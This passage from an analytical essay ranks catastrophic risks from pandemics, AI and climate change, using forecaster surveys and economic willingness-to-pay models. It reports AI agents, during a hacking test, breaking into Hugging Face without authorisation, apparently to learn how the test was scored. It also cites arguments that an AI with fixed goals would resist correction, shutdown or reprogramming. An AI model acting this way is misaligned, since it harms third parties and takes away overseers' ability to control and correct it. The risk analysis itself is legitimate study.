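Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the combined risk from the two kinds of pathogen is about 0.1% a year according to superforecasters and 0.25% according to experts. Martin and Pindyck assumed 2%. Using the forecasters' rates in their 2015 formula, with η = 2 and no other catastrophes considered, reduces willingness to pay from 12.5% of consumption to between 0.6% and 1.6%. Their pandemic programme, the strongest project in their table, costs 2%, so it would fail. At the crude historical rate of 0.8% a year, it would be worth about 5% and pass. The case for the programme therefore depends on whether one trusts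 the forecasters or the historical record, and the forecasters' figures look rather low.

Even the low forecasts have a fat tail. In a follow-up survey that Rose Hadshar describes, superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 10% of people by 2100, and a 1% chance that a natural one would. They considered a death toll above 10% only four or five times less likely than one above 1%, so most of the expected deaths come from the very worst pandemics.

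The two groups differ most on extinction. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply 20 times as many deaths a year from engineered pandemics as the superforecasters' do, and 140 times the yearly risk of extinction. He asked whether society should speed up science if that also brings dangerous biology sooner. If extinction is impossible, both groups' forecasts favour faster science. In one version of his model that includes extinction, the experts' forecasts imply that faster science is a mistake for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is far higher under the superforecasters' forecasts.

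Ordinary pandemics are bad enough to justify substantial spending. Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers (2018) put the expected loss from pandemic influenza at about $500 billion a year, including the value of lives lost. Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Joel Tan (2022) put the expected loss from pandemics generally at more than $800 billion a year. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that adequate preparation would cost about $31 billion a year, and that existing and expected budgets would cover about two-thirds of it. The full $31 billion would pay for itself if it lowered expected losses by about 4% to 6%, depending on which loss estimate is used.

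Glennerster and her colleagues also estimated what one programme would achieve, which few studies do. They found that spending $60 billion on vaccine factories and supplies, then $5 billion a year, would bring a net gain of over $400 billion, because vaccines would reach most of the world within six months.

### AI: surveys of researchers

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, and no physical model predicts one. AI Impacts, which surveys researchers about the future of AI, wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues and analysed the answers of 1,580. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).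 The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

Entering that 10% in a ranking as the chance that everyone dies this century would be a mistake, because the question has no deadline and people could lose control of their future without being killed. About one in ten of those invited replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the previous round because he thought many of the questions took a doomer's point of view.

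AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of the extinction question got similar answers in 2023, and that 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. The completion rate is a good answer to the worry about drop-outs, but it doesn't cover people like Dietterich who never started.

Small changes in wording do matter elsewhere in the survey. Portfolio notes that researchers gave a median date of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The choice of respondents also matters a lot. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study of a Harvard audience, people answered a close copy of the extinction question before the event and gave a mean of 50.5%, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend.

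### AI: forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asks narrower questions with deadlines. Its standard definition of a catastrophe is AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The next table compares the 2022 tournament, as Hadshar reports it, with a survey from May and June 2026. The 2026 medians that assume no scenario come from a Bloomberg column carried by the Greek site Insider.gr, and the medians for slow and rapid AI progress come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

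| Who gave the forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice theirs in 2026. The 2022 and 2026 panels had different members, so this doesn't mean that any particular expert became less worried. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 rose tenfold between 2022 and 2026, even though almost half of the time to 2030 had already passed.

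The speed of AI progress now affects the estimates more than the choice of panel does. It also affects how AI compares with other catastrophic risks. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

Superforecasters and experts disagree much more about extinction. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts put it at 3%. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed, the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

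Ord's 10% for AI over the next century is about 26 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, although his definition is broader than extinction. Both still rank AI first and nuclear war well behind it. But the superforecasters' order depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. For events that kill over 10% of people, they put nuclear weapons at 4% and AI at 2.13%.

An even looser definition gives much higher estimates. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or some intangible harm to civilisation. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 85%. The risks surely overlap, but these estimates are still hard to reconcile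 with those of the institute's panel. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI event would kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by 2035.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses how people might lose control of AI systems but gives no probability of its own because experts disagree so widely. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a new project in which AI systems make the forecasts. The systems estimate the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These estimates are close to those of the human panels, perhaps because the systems had access to the panels' forecasts.

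### Which forecasters to believe

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, so the results so far don't settle which group is right. Both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

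That is a reason to trust the experts on how fast AI improves, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between a person's accuracy on the 38 questions and their view of the long-run dangers. A forecaster who was wrong about mathematics contests could still be right that AI won't kill a billion people. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, that nothing changes or that the current trend continues, and neither rule is much use for an event without precedent.

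AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities come from no validated model or method, and that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a number it can't explain. One of its two authors advises the institute's panel and thinks the work is extremely valuable, so the objection is to extinction forecasts, not to forecasting in general. It is reasonable to demand that a government explain the estimate behind a restriction, but a government that spends almost nothing on safety should equally have to explain the estimate behind that choice.

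### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's researchers did not know it was happening. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

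This makes it much harder to doubt that large numbers of AI agents would work together to do something their developers had not allowed, though such doubt was reasonable before. But the agents killed nobody, and breaking into a company takes far less capability than killing a tenth of humanity or resisting being switched off.

Harford hopes we can learn something about large losses from small ones, which we can observe. This works for earthquakes, because small and large ones follow a stable pattern. With AI, a small disaster may change the odds of a large one, because companies and governments react to it. Some of the institute's forecasters expected early warnings to lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of the population.

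The experts' 5% estimate for 2100 dates from before the attack. Someone who held that view should raise their estimate to about 14% if they think such an attack was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, or to about 7% if they think it was one and a half times as likely. They can't determine the right multiple from the attack itself.

### What AI safety spending buys

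The earlier estimate of $50 million for the world's spending on catastrophic AI risk in 2020 is badly out of date, and AI companies don't publish comparable totals. Nobody has measured how much the spending reduces the risk either, so the closest substitute is expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the paper behind the MIT survey, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also asked the experts to assess the risks if society took pragmatic precautions. Five risks then stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe, compared with 18 at 10% or more without the precautions. However, all 24 stayed above 5%, and the paper doesn't estimate what the precautions would cost.

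Combining such forecasts with a spending model can mislead. Jones's model starts from the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, but a panel's forecast for 2100 already includes the precautions its members expect people to take. If they give a low number because they expect governments to act, using that number as a reason not to act would be circular.

Both groups in the tournament gave AI risk the largest share of an extra $10,000. But in the final survey, the superforecasters gave nuclear war the most when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers. Hadshar suggests that they thought work on AI risk was underfunded, even though they didn't think it deserved the largest total.

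### The figures side by side

| Input | Kind of evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100 | Physical model | 2.8°C under current policies, 2.3–2.5°C with pledges |
| Chance of over 5°C by 2100 | Physical model, rough scaling | Well below 5% |
| Loss from a further 1.4°C | Economic model and statistics | 2% to 17% of output, or more |
| Cost of holding warming to 2°C | Economic model | 1.3% to 2.7% of output in 2050 |
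| Climate finance | Accounts | About $1.9 trillion a year |
| Pandemic that kills over 1% | Frequency data | 0.3% to 1.9% a year |
| The same, including engineered pathogens | Expert judgement | 0.1% to 0.25% a year |
| Expected loss from pandemics | Frequency data and economic model | $500 billion to over $800 billion a year |
| Cost of pandemic preparation | Expert costing | About $31 billion a year, two-thirds funded |
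| AI kills over 10% by 2100 | Expert judgement | 2% to 10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Expert judgement | 0.12% to 20% |
| Loss if AI kills everyone | Value judgement | Depends on whether future people count |
| Risk removed by AI safety spending | Expert judgement | Not measured |

### When weak evidence should change a decision

Maximising expected value requires the mean of the possible probabilities, but forecasting panels mostly report medians, which can be very different. Giving equal weight to the worried group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% produces a mean of about 10%, which would hardly change if the sceptics lowered their estimate to zero. Some people prefer to average the orders of magnitude, which gives about 1.5%, but that is not the right probability for calculating an expected loss.

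Suppose two dangers each have a 1% chance a year of costing $1 trillion. For one, the 1% comes from a long record of similar events. For the other, half the experts say 1.9% and half say 0.1%, and nobody knows which half is right. The expected loss is $10 billion a year in both cases. If society must decide today and will never learn more, it should treat the two dangers alike and pay up to $10 billion a year to remove either one.

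This changes if society can learn more. If removing either danger costs $12 billion a year, further study of the well-recorded one would not change the decision. But research that settled the experts' dispute would have an even chance of showing that the risk is 1.9%. Removing that danger would then be worth $19 billion a year, $7 billion more than it costs. The research is therefore worth up to $3.5 billion for every year society can use the answer.

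If protection costs $8 billion, the research is just as valuable, because it might show that the money would be wasted. But this doesn't justify delaying protection, because society can start paying for it now, do the research at the same time, and stop paying if the risk turns out to be 0.1%.

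## Entering AI beside climate: a worked ranking

Neither Posner's tests nor Martin and Pindyck's table includes AI, so comparing it with climate change requires new calculations. The ones below use these authors' methods but don't come from their work, and the AI inputs are illustrations rather than estimates.

### Posner's test on current budgets

In this application of Posner's inverse test, the AI loss is the death of all 8 billion people. The climate loss is a permanent 20% fall in world output, as in Posner's example, plus an assumed 100 million deaths. Each life counts as $2 million in both cases, so the calculation does not use Posner's special low value for tiny risks. With world output at about $100 trillion a year and a discount rate of 3%, the climate loss comes to about $870 trillion.

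Spending on AI safety is hard to estimate. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Longview, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. But its author doesn't know the total of unpublished grants, and AI companies also do their own safety work. The table therefore uses two figures, $1 billion and $10 billion a year. For climate, it uses the full $1.9 trillion of climate finance and a tenth of that, because not all of the money is a cost of prevention.

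The AI probabilities are the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100, 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from experts. The higher climate probability comes from Martin and Pindyck's table. The lower one reflects the newer evidence that the chance of warming above 5 degrees this century is well below 5%.

| Danger | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability | Estimated yearly probability | Gap |
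|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $1 billion | $16 quadrillion | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,600 | 800 to 6,000 |
| AI, wider count | $10 billion | $16 quadrillion | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,600 | 80 to 600 |
| Climate | $1.9 trillion | $870 trillion | 1 in 460 | Under 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 250 | At most 2 |
| Climate, a tenth of the finance | $190 billion | $870 trillion | 1 in 4,600 | Under 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 250 | At most 18 |

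The gap is wider for AI than for climate in every combination, but this would no longer be certain if each life were valued at $50,000, Posner's low value. The AI gap with $10 billion of spending would then shrink to between 2 and 15, while the climate gap could still be as high as 14.

Parson's objection about the next dollar also applies here. If 1% more spending lowers a risk by only 0.01%, more spending makes sense only when the gap is above 100. Most of the AI range passes that test, but a gap of 80 does not. Judging by the budgets, AI seems to be the more neglected danger, as long as spending can reduce it at least a little.

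### Adding AI to the seven catastrophes

In Martin and Pindyck's model, the burden of a catastrophe is λ ÷ (β − 1) when η = 2 and growth and time preference are both 2%. The burdens of the original seven catastrophes add up to 0.0136, which lowers R, the denominator of the welfare formula, from 0.04 to 0.0264. Each catastrophe's B is its burden divided by R.

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a λ of 0.004, the same as climate, and a β of 1.5, which makes the average loss 40%. Its burden is 0.004 ÷ 0.5, or 0.008, which is six times the burden of climate, although the average loss is only twice as large. The burden is so much larger because extreme losses are much more likely. An AI catastrophe would have a 1 in 32 chance of destroying more than 90% of consumption, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a climate catastrophe.

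With AI included, R falls to 0.0184. Society would give up about 30% of its consumption to remove the AI risk, more than for any of the other seven catastrophes. Willingness to pay to avert a climate catastrophe rises from 4.8% to 6.7%, because AI adds to the background risk.

These inputs are pessimistic. A λ of 0.004 means about a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while the experts in the 2026 survey put it at 5%. The higher figure is useful for showing how a big new danger affects the rest of the list.

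### If nothing can reduce the AI risk

In the original table, climate's ratio of B to K at η = 2 was 1.21, below the hurdle of 1.45. If society has to live with the AI risk, the ratio rises to 1.74 and the hurdle only to 1.65, so climate moves from "leave" to "avert".

The extra background risk raises every B by 43%. The hurdle rises more slowly than climate's ratio because the 1 in the hurdle's formula stays fixed, but earthquakes still fall just short of the hurdle.

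Adding climate to the list improves welfare by the equivalent of only about 0.2% of consumption. The result is also sensitive to the assumptions about AI. Climate makes the list only if the AI burden is above about 0.0064, so a λ of 0.003 would leave it off. The calculation also gives AI no benefits. If AI also raised growth by more than about 0.16 percentage points a year, future people would be rich enough that society should leave climate alone.

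The effect reverses if AI kills everyone instead of making survivors poorer. As Growiec and Prettner note, a constant risk of extinction works like a higher discount rate. There is less reason to protect the climate for people who may never live. But a risk of 0.05% a year would lower willingness to pay for climate protection only from 4.8% to 4.7%.

### If society can pay to remove it

Suppose a permanent tax on consumption would remove the AI risk completely. If society pays it, the hurdle for climate includes the benefit of the AI project and rises to 2.08. Climate's ratio is still 1.74, so it falls short of the hurdle by exactly the same proportion as in the original table.

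This makes sense because removing the AI risk returns R to the value it would have had without that risk. The tax leaves people poorer, but it takes the same share of consumption whether or not they also protect the climate. The climate decision is therefore the same as in a world without AI risk, however high the tax is.

The tax does determine whether society should remove the AI risk at all. If all the other dangers remain, removing it is worth 30% of consumption. If society also averts pandemics, nuclear terrorism and so on, the background risk is lower, and the most it should pay to remove the AI risk is about 21%. If the tax is below 21%, society should remove the AI risk and leave climate alone. If the tax is higher, it should avert the climate catastrophe instead and live with the AI risk.

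Some AI policies, such as strict limits on research, might mainly slow growth year after year, which a tax describes poorly. At η = 2, each percentage point of growth given up lowers R by 0.01, while removing the AI risk raises R by 0.008. Removing the risk is therefore worth up to 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, whatever society does about the other dangers.

That is a large sacrifice, since growth of 1.2% instead of 2% would leave people about a third poorer after 50 years and 55% poorer after a century. But it is far less than the 8 points that society would give up in Jones's example, where AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. Giving up 8 points of growth forever would not be worth it to avoid a risk of this size that leaves survivors.

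Unlike a tax, slower growth also changes the climate decision. If removing the AI risk lowers growth by more than about 0.64 percentage points, future people will be poor enough to make climate change worth averting too.

### How the ranking changes with the inputs

The next table varies the AI inputs and keeps everything else the same. The last column assumes that nothing can reduce the AI risk.

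| AI arrival rate (λ) | Average AI loss (β) | Willingness to pay, AI | Willingness to pay, climate | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI risk | – | – | 4.8% | Leave |
| 0.0007 | 40% (1.5) | 5.3% | 5.1% | Leave |
| 0.004 | 20% (4) | 5.0% | 5.0% | Leave |
| 0.004 | 33% (2) | 15.1% | 5.6% | Leave |
| 0.003 | 40% (1.5) | 22.7% | 6.1% | Leave |
| 0.004 | 40% (1.5) | 30.3% | 6.7% | Avert |
| 0.004 | 44% (1.25) | 60.5% | 11.3% | Avert |
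| 0.01 | 40% (1.5) | 75.6% | 17.1% | Avert |

If the average loss from an AI catastrophe is 44% rather than 40%, willingness to pay to avert it doubles from 30% to 60%, but nobody could estimate the loss that precisely.

The row with a λ of 0.0007 matches the experts' 5% chance by 2100. The experts were asked about deaths, but Martin and Pindyck's later formula makes the death of 10% of the population about as bad as a 41% fall in consumption, so an average loss of 40% is a reasonable equivalent. On these figures, willingness to pay to avert an AI catastrophe is almost exactly equal to that for climate. With the superforecasters' 2.4% chance, the AI figure falls to about 2.5%, half the figure for climate.

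But the climate row is doubtful too. If a climate catastrophe also had only a 5% chance by 2100, its burden would fall by more than four-fifths, and AI would rank higher even on the superforecasters' estimate. Bilal and Känzig's high estimate of climate damage would instead raise the burden. If, roughly, a loss averaging 17% arrived about once in 75 years, willingness to pay to avert climate catastrophe would be about 12%, and averting it would be worth a cost of 4% whatever society did about AI.

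The list also depends on the rate of time preference, which Martin and Pindyck regard as a choice for policymakers, with no single correct value. If the rate were below about 1.4% instead of 2%, climate would belong on the list even without any AI risk.

### Where the model stops

The formula applies only when β is greater than η − 1, so it can't be used for a catastrophe with an average loss of 50% or more at η = 2, or 25% or more at η = 4. The AI row has an average loss of 40%, so the formula gives no result for it at η = 4.

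The other dangers tighten these limits, since R must stay above zero after all the burdens are subtracted. With a λ of 0.004, the average AI loss must be below about 46% at η = 2 and about 21% at η = 4. Adding the main AI row also lowers the highest workable η from about 4.3 to about 2.3, near the bottom of the range that financial economists use. So the model can't show whether a more cautious society would still put AI first.

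Extinction, a loss of 100%, doesn't fit at any η above 1, but the method that counts deaths can handle it. With η still at 2 and a life worth seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime, the results for each danger on its own are:

| Danger | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| AI extinction, experts' 3% by 2100 | 6.3% |
| Climate catastrophe, 2015 inputs | 3.3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 | 0.8% |

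AI ranks above climate change if its chance of killing everyone is higher than about 2% a century. The experts' estimate is above that threshold and the superforecasters' is below it, so the ranking depends on which panel's estimate is used.

This counts only people now alive. If about three future generations counted equally with them, AI would be as large a risk as climate change even on the superforecasters' figures. Anyone who gives substantial weight to the more distant future will put AI first on either panel's figures, unless they think climate change could also cause extinction or make it more likely.

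### Links between the dangers

The calculation so far treats AI, pandemics and climate change as independent, but they probably aren't. If AI helped people design pathogens and raised the arrival rate of the mega-virus from 0.02 to 0.03, the extra burden would be 0.0025, nearly twice that of climate change.

Links between risks also affect the choice of policy. Martin and Pindyck's methods for partial prevention and linked risks can be combined to value a programme that reduces several dangers a little. A programme that prevented a tenth of AI catastrophes and a tenth of pandemics would remove burdens of 0.0008 and 0.0005, which together almost equal the entire burden of climate change. If it cost 1% of consumption, it would be a much better buy than climate policy at 4%, but an analyst who counted only one of its two effects would undervalue it.

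AI could also lower the cost of climate policy if it brings breakthroughs in energy such as fusion power, which Growiec and Prettner think is possible. Cutting the assumed 4% cost by about a sixth would put climate on the list at η = 2, whatever happens to the AI risk. The IPCC's cost estimate is already below that reduced cost, so climate may make the list without AI breakthroughs.

Growiec and Prettner also describe the opposite possibility, in which very fast growth run by AI causes severe climate change. People would want to change course when they saw the danger, but an AI that had fixed its goals earlier would resist. In that case some of the climate risk is AI risk, and work on keeping AI systems correctable would reduce both.

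### The case for AI first

Growiec and Prettner make the strongest economic case for prioritizing AI risk. They estimate that humanity would have an expected lifespan of at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers. They think nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of 10 or 100, and advanced AI without reliable safeguards would probably reduce it to decades. They also argue that society would get only one attempt, because an AI that had taken control would not let people switch it off or reprogram it, whereas most other policies leave some room to learn from mistakes.

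The claim about decades depends on the higher estimates of the risk. The estimates they collect range from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will kill everyone. They also report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of near or total extinction by 2100 at about 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that. At that rate, humanity could expect to last about 2,500 years before AI ended it, still far less than the hundreds of thousands of years it might otherwise last.

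Growiec and Prettner say that even on LeCun's view, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to be safe. That figure doesn't match his estimate, because it uses a risk of about 2% given an AI takeover, and their own breakdown of LeCun's view gives a takeover only a 0.5% chance. With an immediate risk of 0.01%, and their usual 30% growth and 3% discount rate, their method gives about 0.2% of consumption. This is an upper limit, but it would still be more than $100 billion a year worldwide, far above most guesses at current spending.

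Posner offered another reason for caution about AI, although he didn't apply it to a budget. Parson describes Posner's "modest version of the precautionary principle" as holding that people in rich countries gain little welfare from more consumption, so extra wealth is unlikely to justify an extra risk of catastrophe. Parson thinks this may well be right but complains that Posner never made it precise. If it is right, the growth lost by slowing AI down is worth less than it looks.

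### The case for climate first

Posner argued, and Parson agrees, that scientific uncertainty usually strengthens the case for acting on climate change, because the outcome could be much better or much worse than the best guess and people mind bad surprises more than they welcome good ones. This argument applies at least as well to AI, as do most of Weitzman's reasons for putting climate first. The exception is that the climate responds slowly to a late correction.

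A better argument for climate today is that people know how to reduce the risk. Lower emissions mean less warming, and the remaining dispute is mostly about the cost and the damage. For AI, nobody has measured how much safety spending lowers the risk, and the reduction needed to justify the spending depends heavily on the starting probability. With a λ of 0.004, a programme costing 1% of consumption would have to prevent about 4% of AI catastrophes to be worth funding alongside the other projects, but with the experts' λ of 0.0007 it would have to prevent about 27%.

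This is a good reason to doubt very large AI budgets, but a weaker reason to doubt spending the next few billion dollars. A programme costing 0.01% of world consumption would justify its cost by preventing less than 0.3% of AI catastrophes, even at the experts' rate, and it would hardly affect what society could spend on the climate.

### The case for funding both

Posner wanted more effort against all four dangers he analysed, and Shulman and Thornley's package also covers several. Martin and Pindyck's warning against averting every catastrophe is a reason to hesitate, but in their model some mistakes cost far more than others.

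Suppose removing the main AI risk, with a λ of 0.004, would cost 5% of consumption. Society should then pay to remove that risk but not to avert climate change, which would cost 4%. Paying for both would be equivalent to losing about 0.7% of consumption compared with the best choice, while leaving the AI risk in place would be equivalent to losing about 16%.

If society pays the 5% but the true arrival rate is the experts' 0.0007, it has overpaid, and the mistake costs about 1.4%. If the AI risk doesn't exist, society has wasted the full 5%. Someone who didn't know which case was real would probably want to act on AI, and would lose little by acting on climate too.

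The argument for funding both depends on these costs. If removing the AI risk cost 20% of consumption, it would be barely worthwhile at the higher arrival rate and a serious waste at the lower one. Governments could then still fund climate policy and the cheapest AI safety work, but they would need much better evidence before funding the rest of that work.
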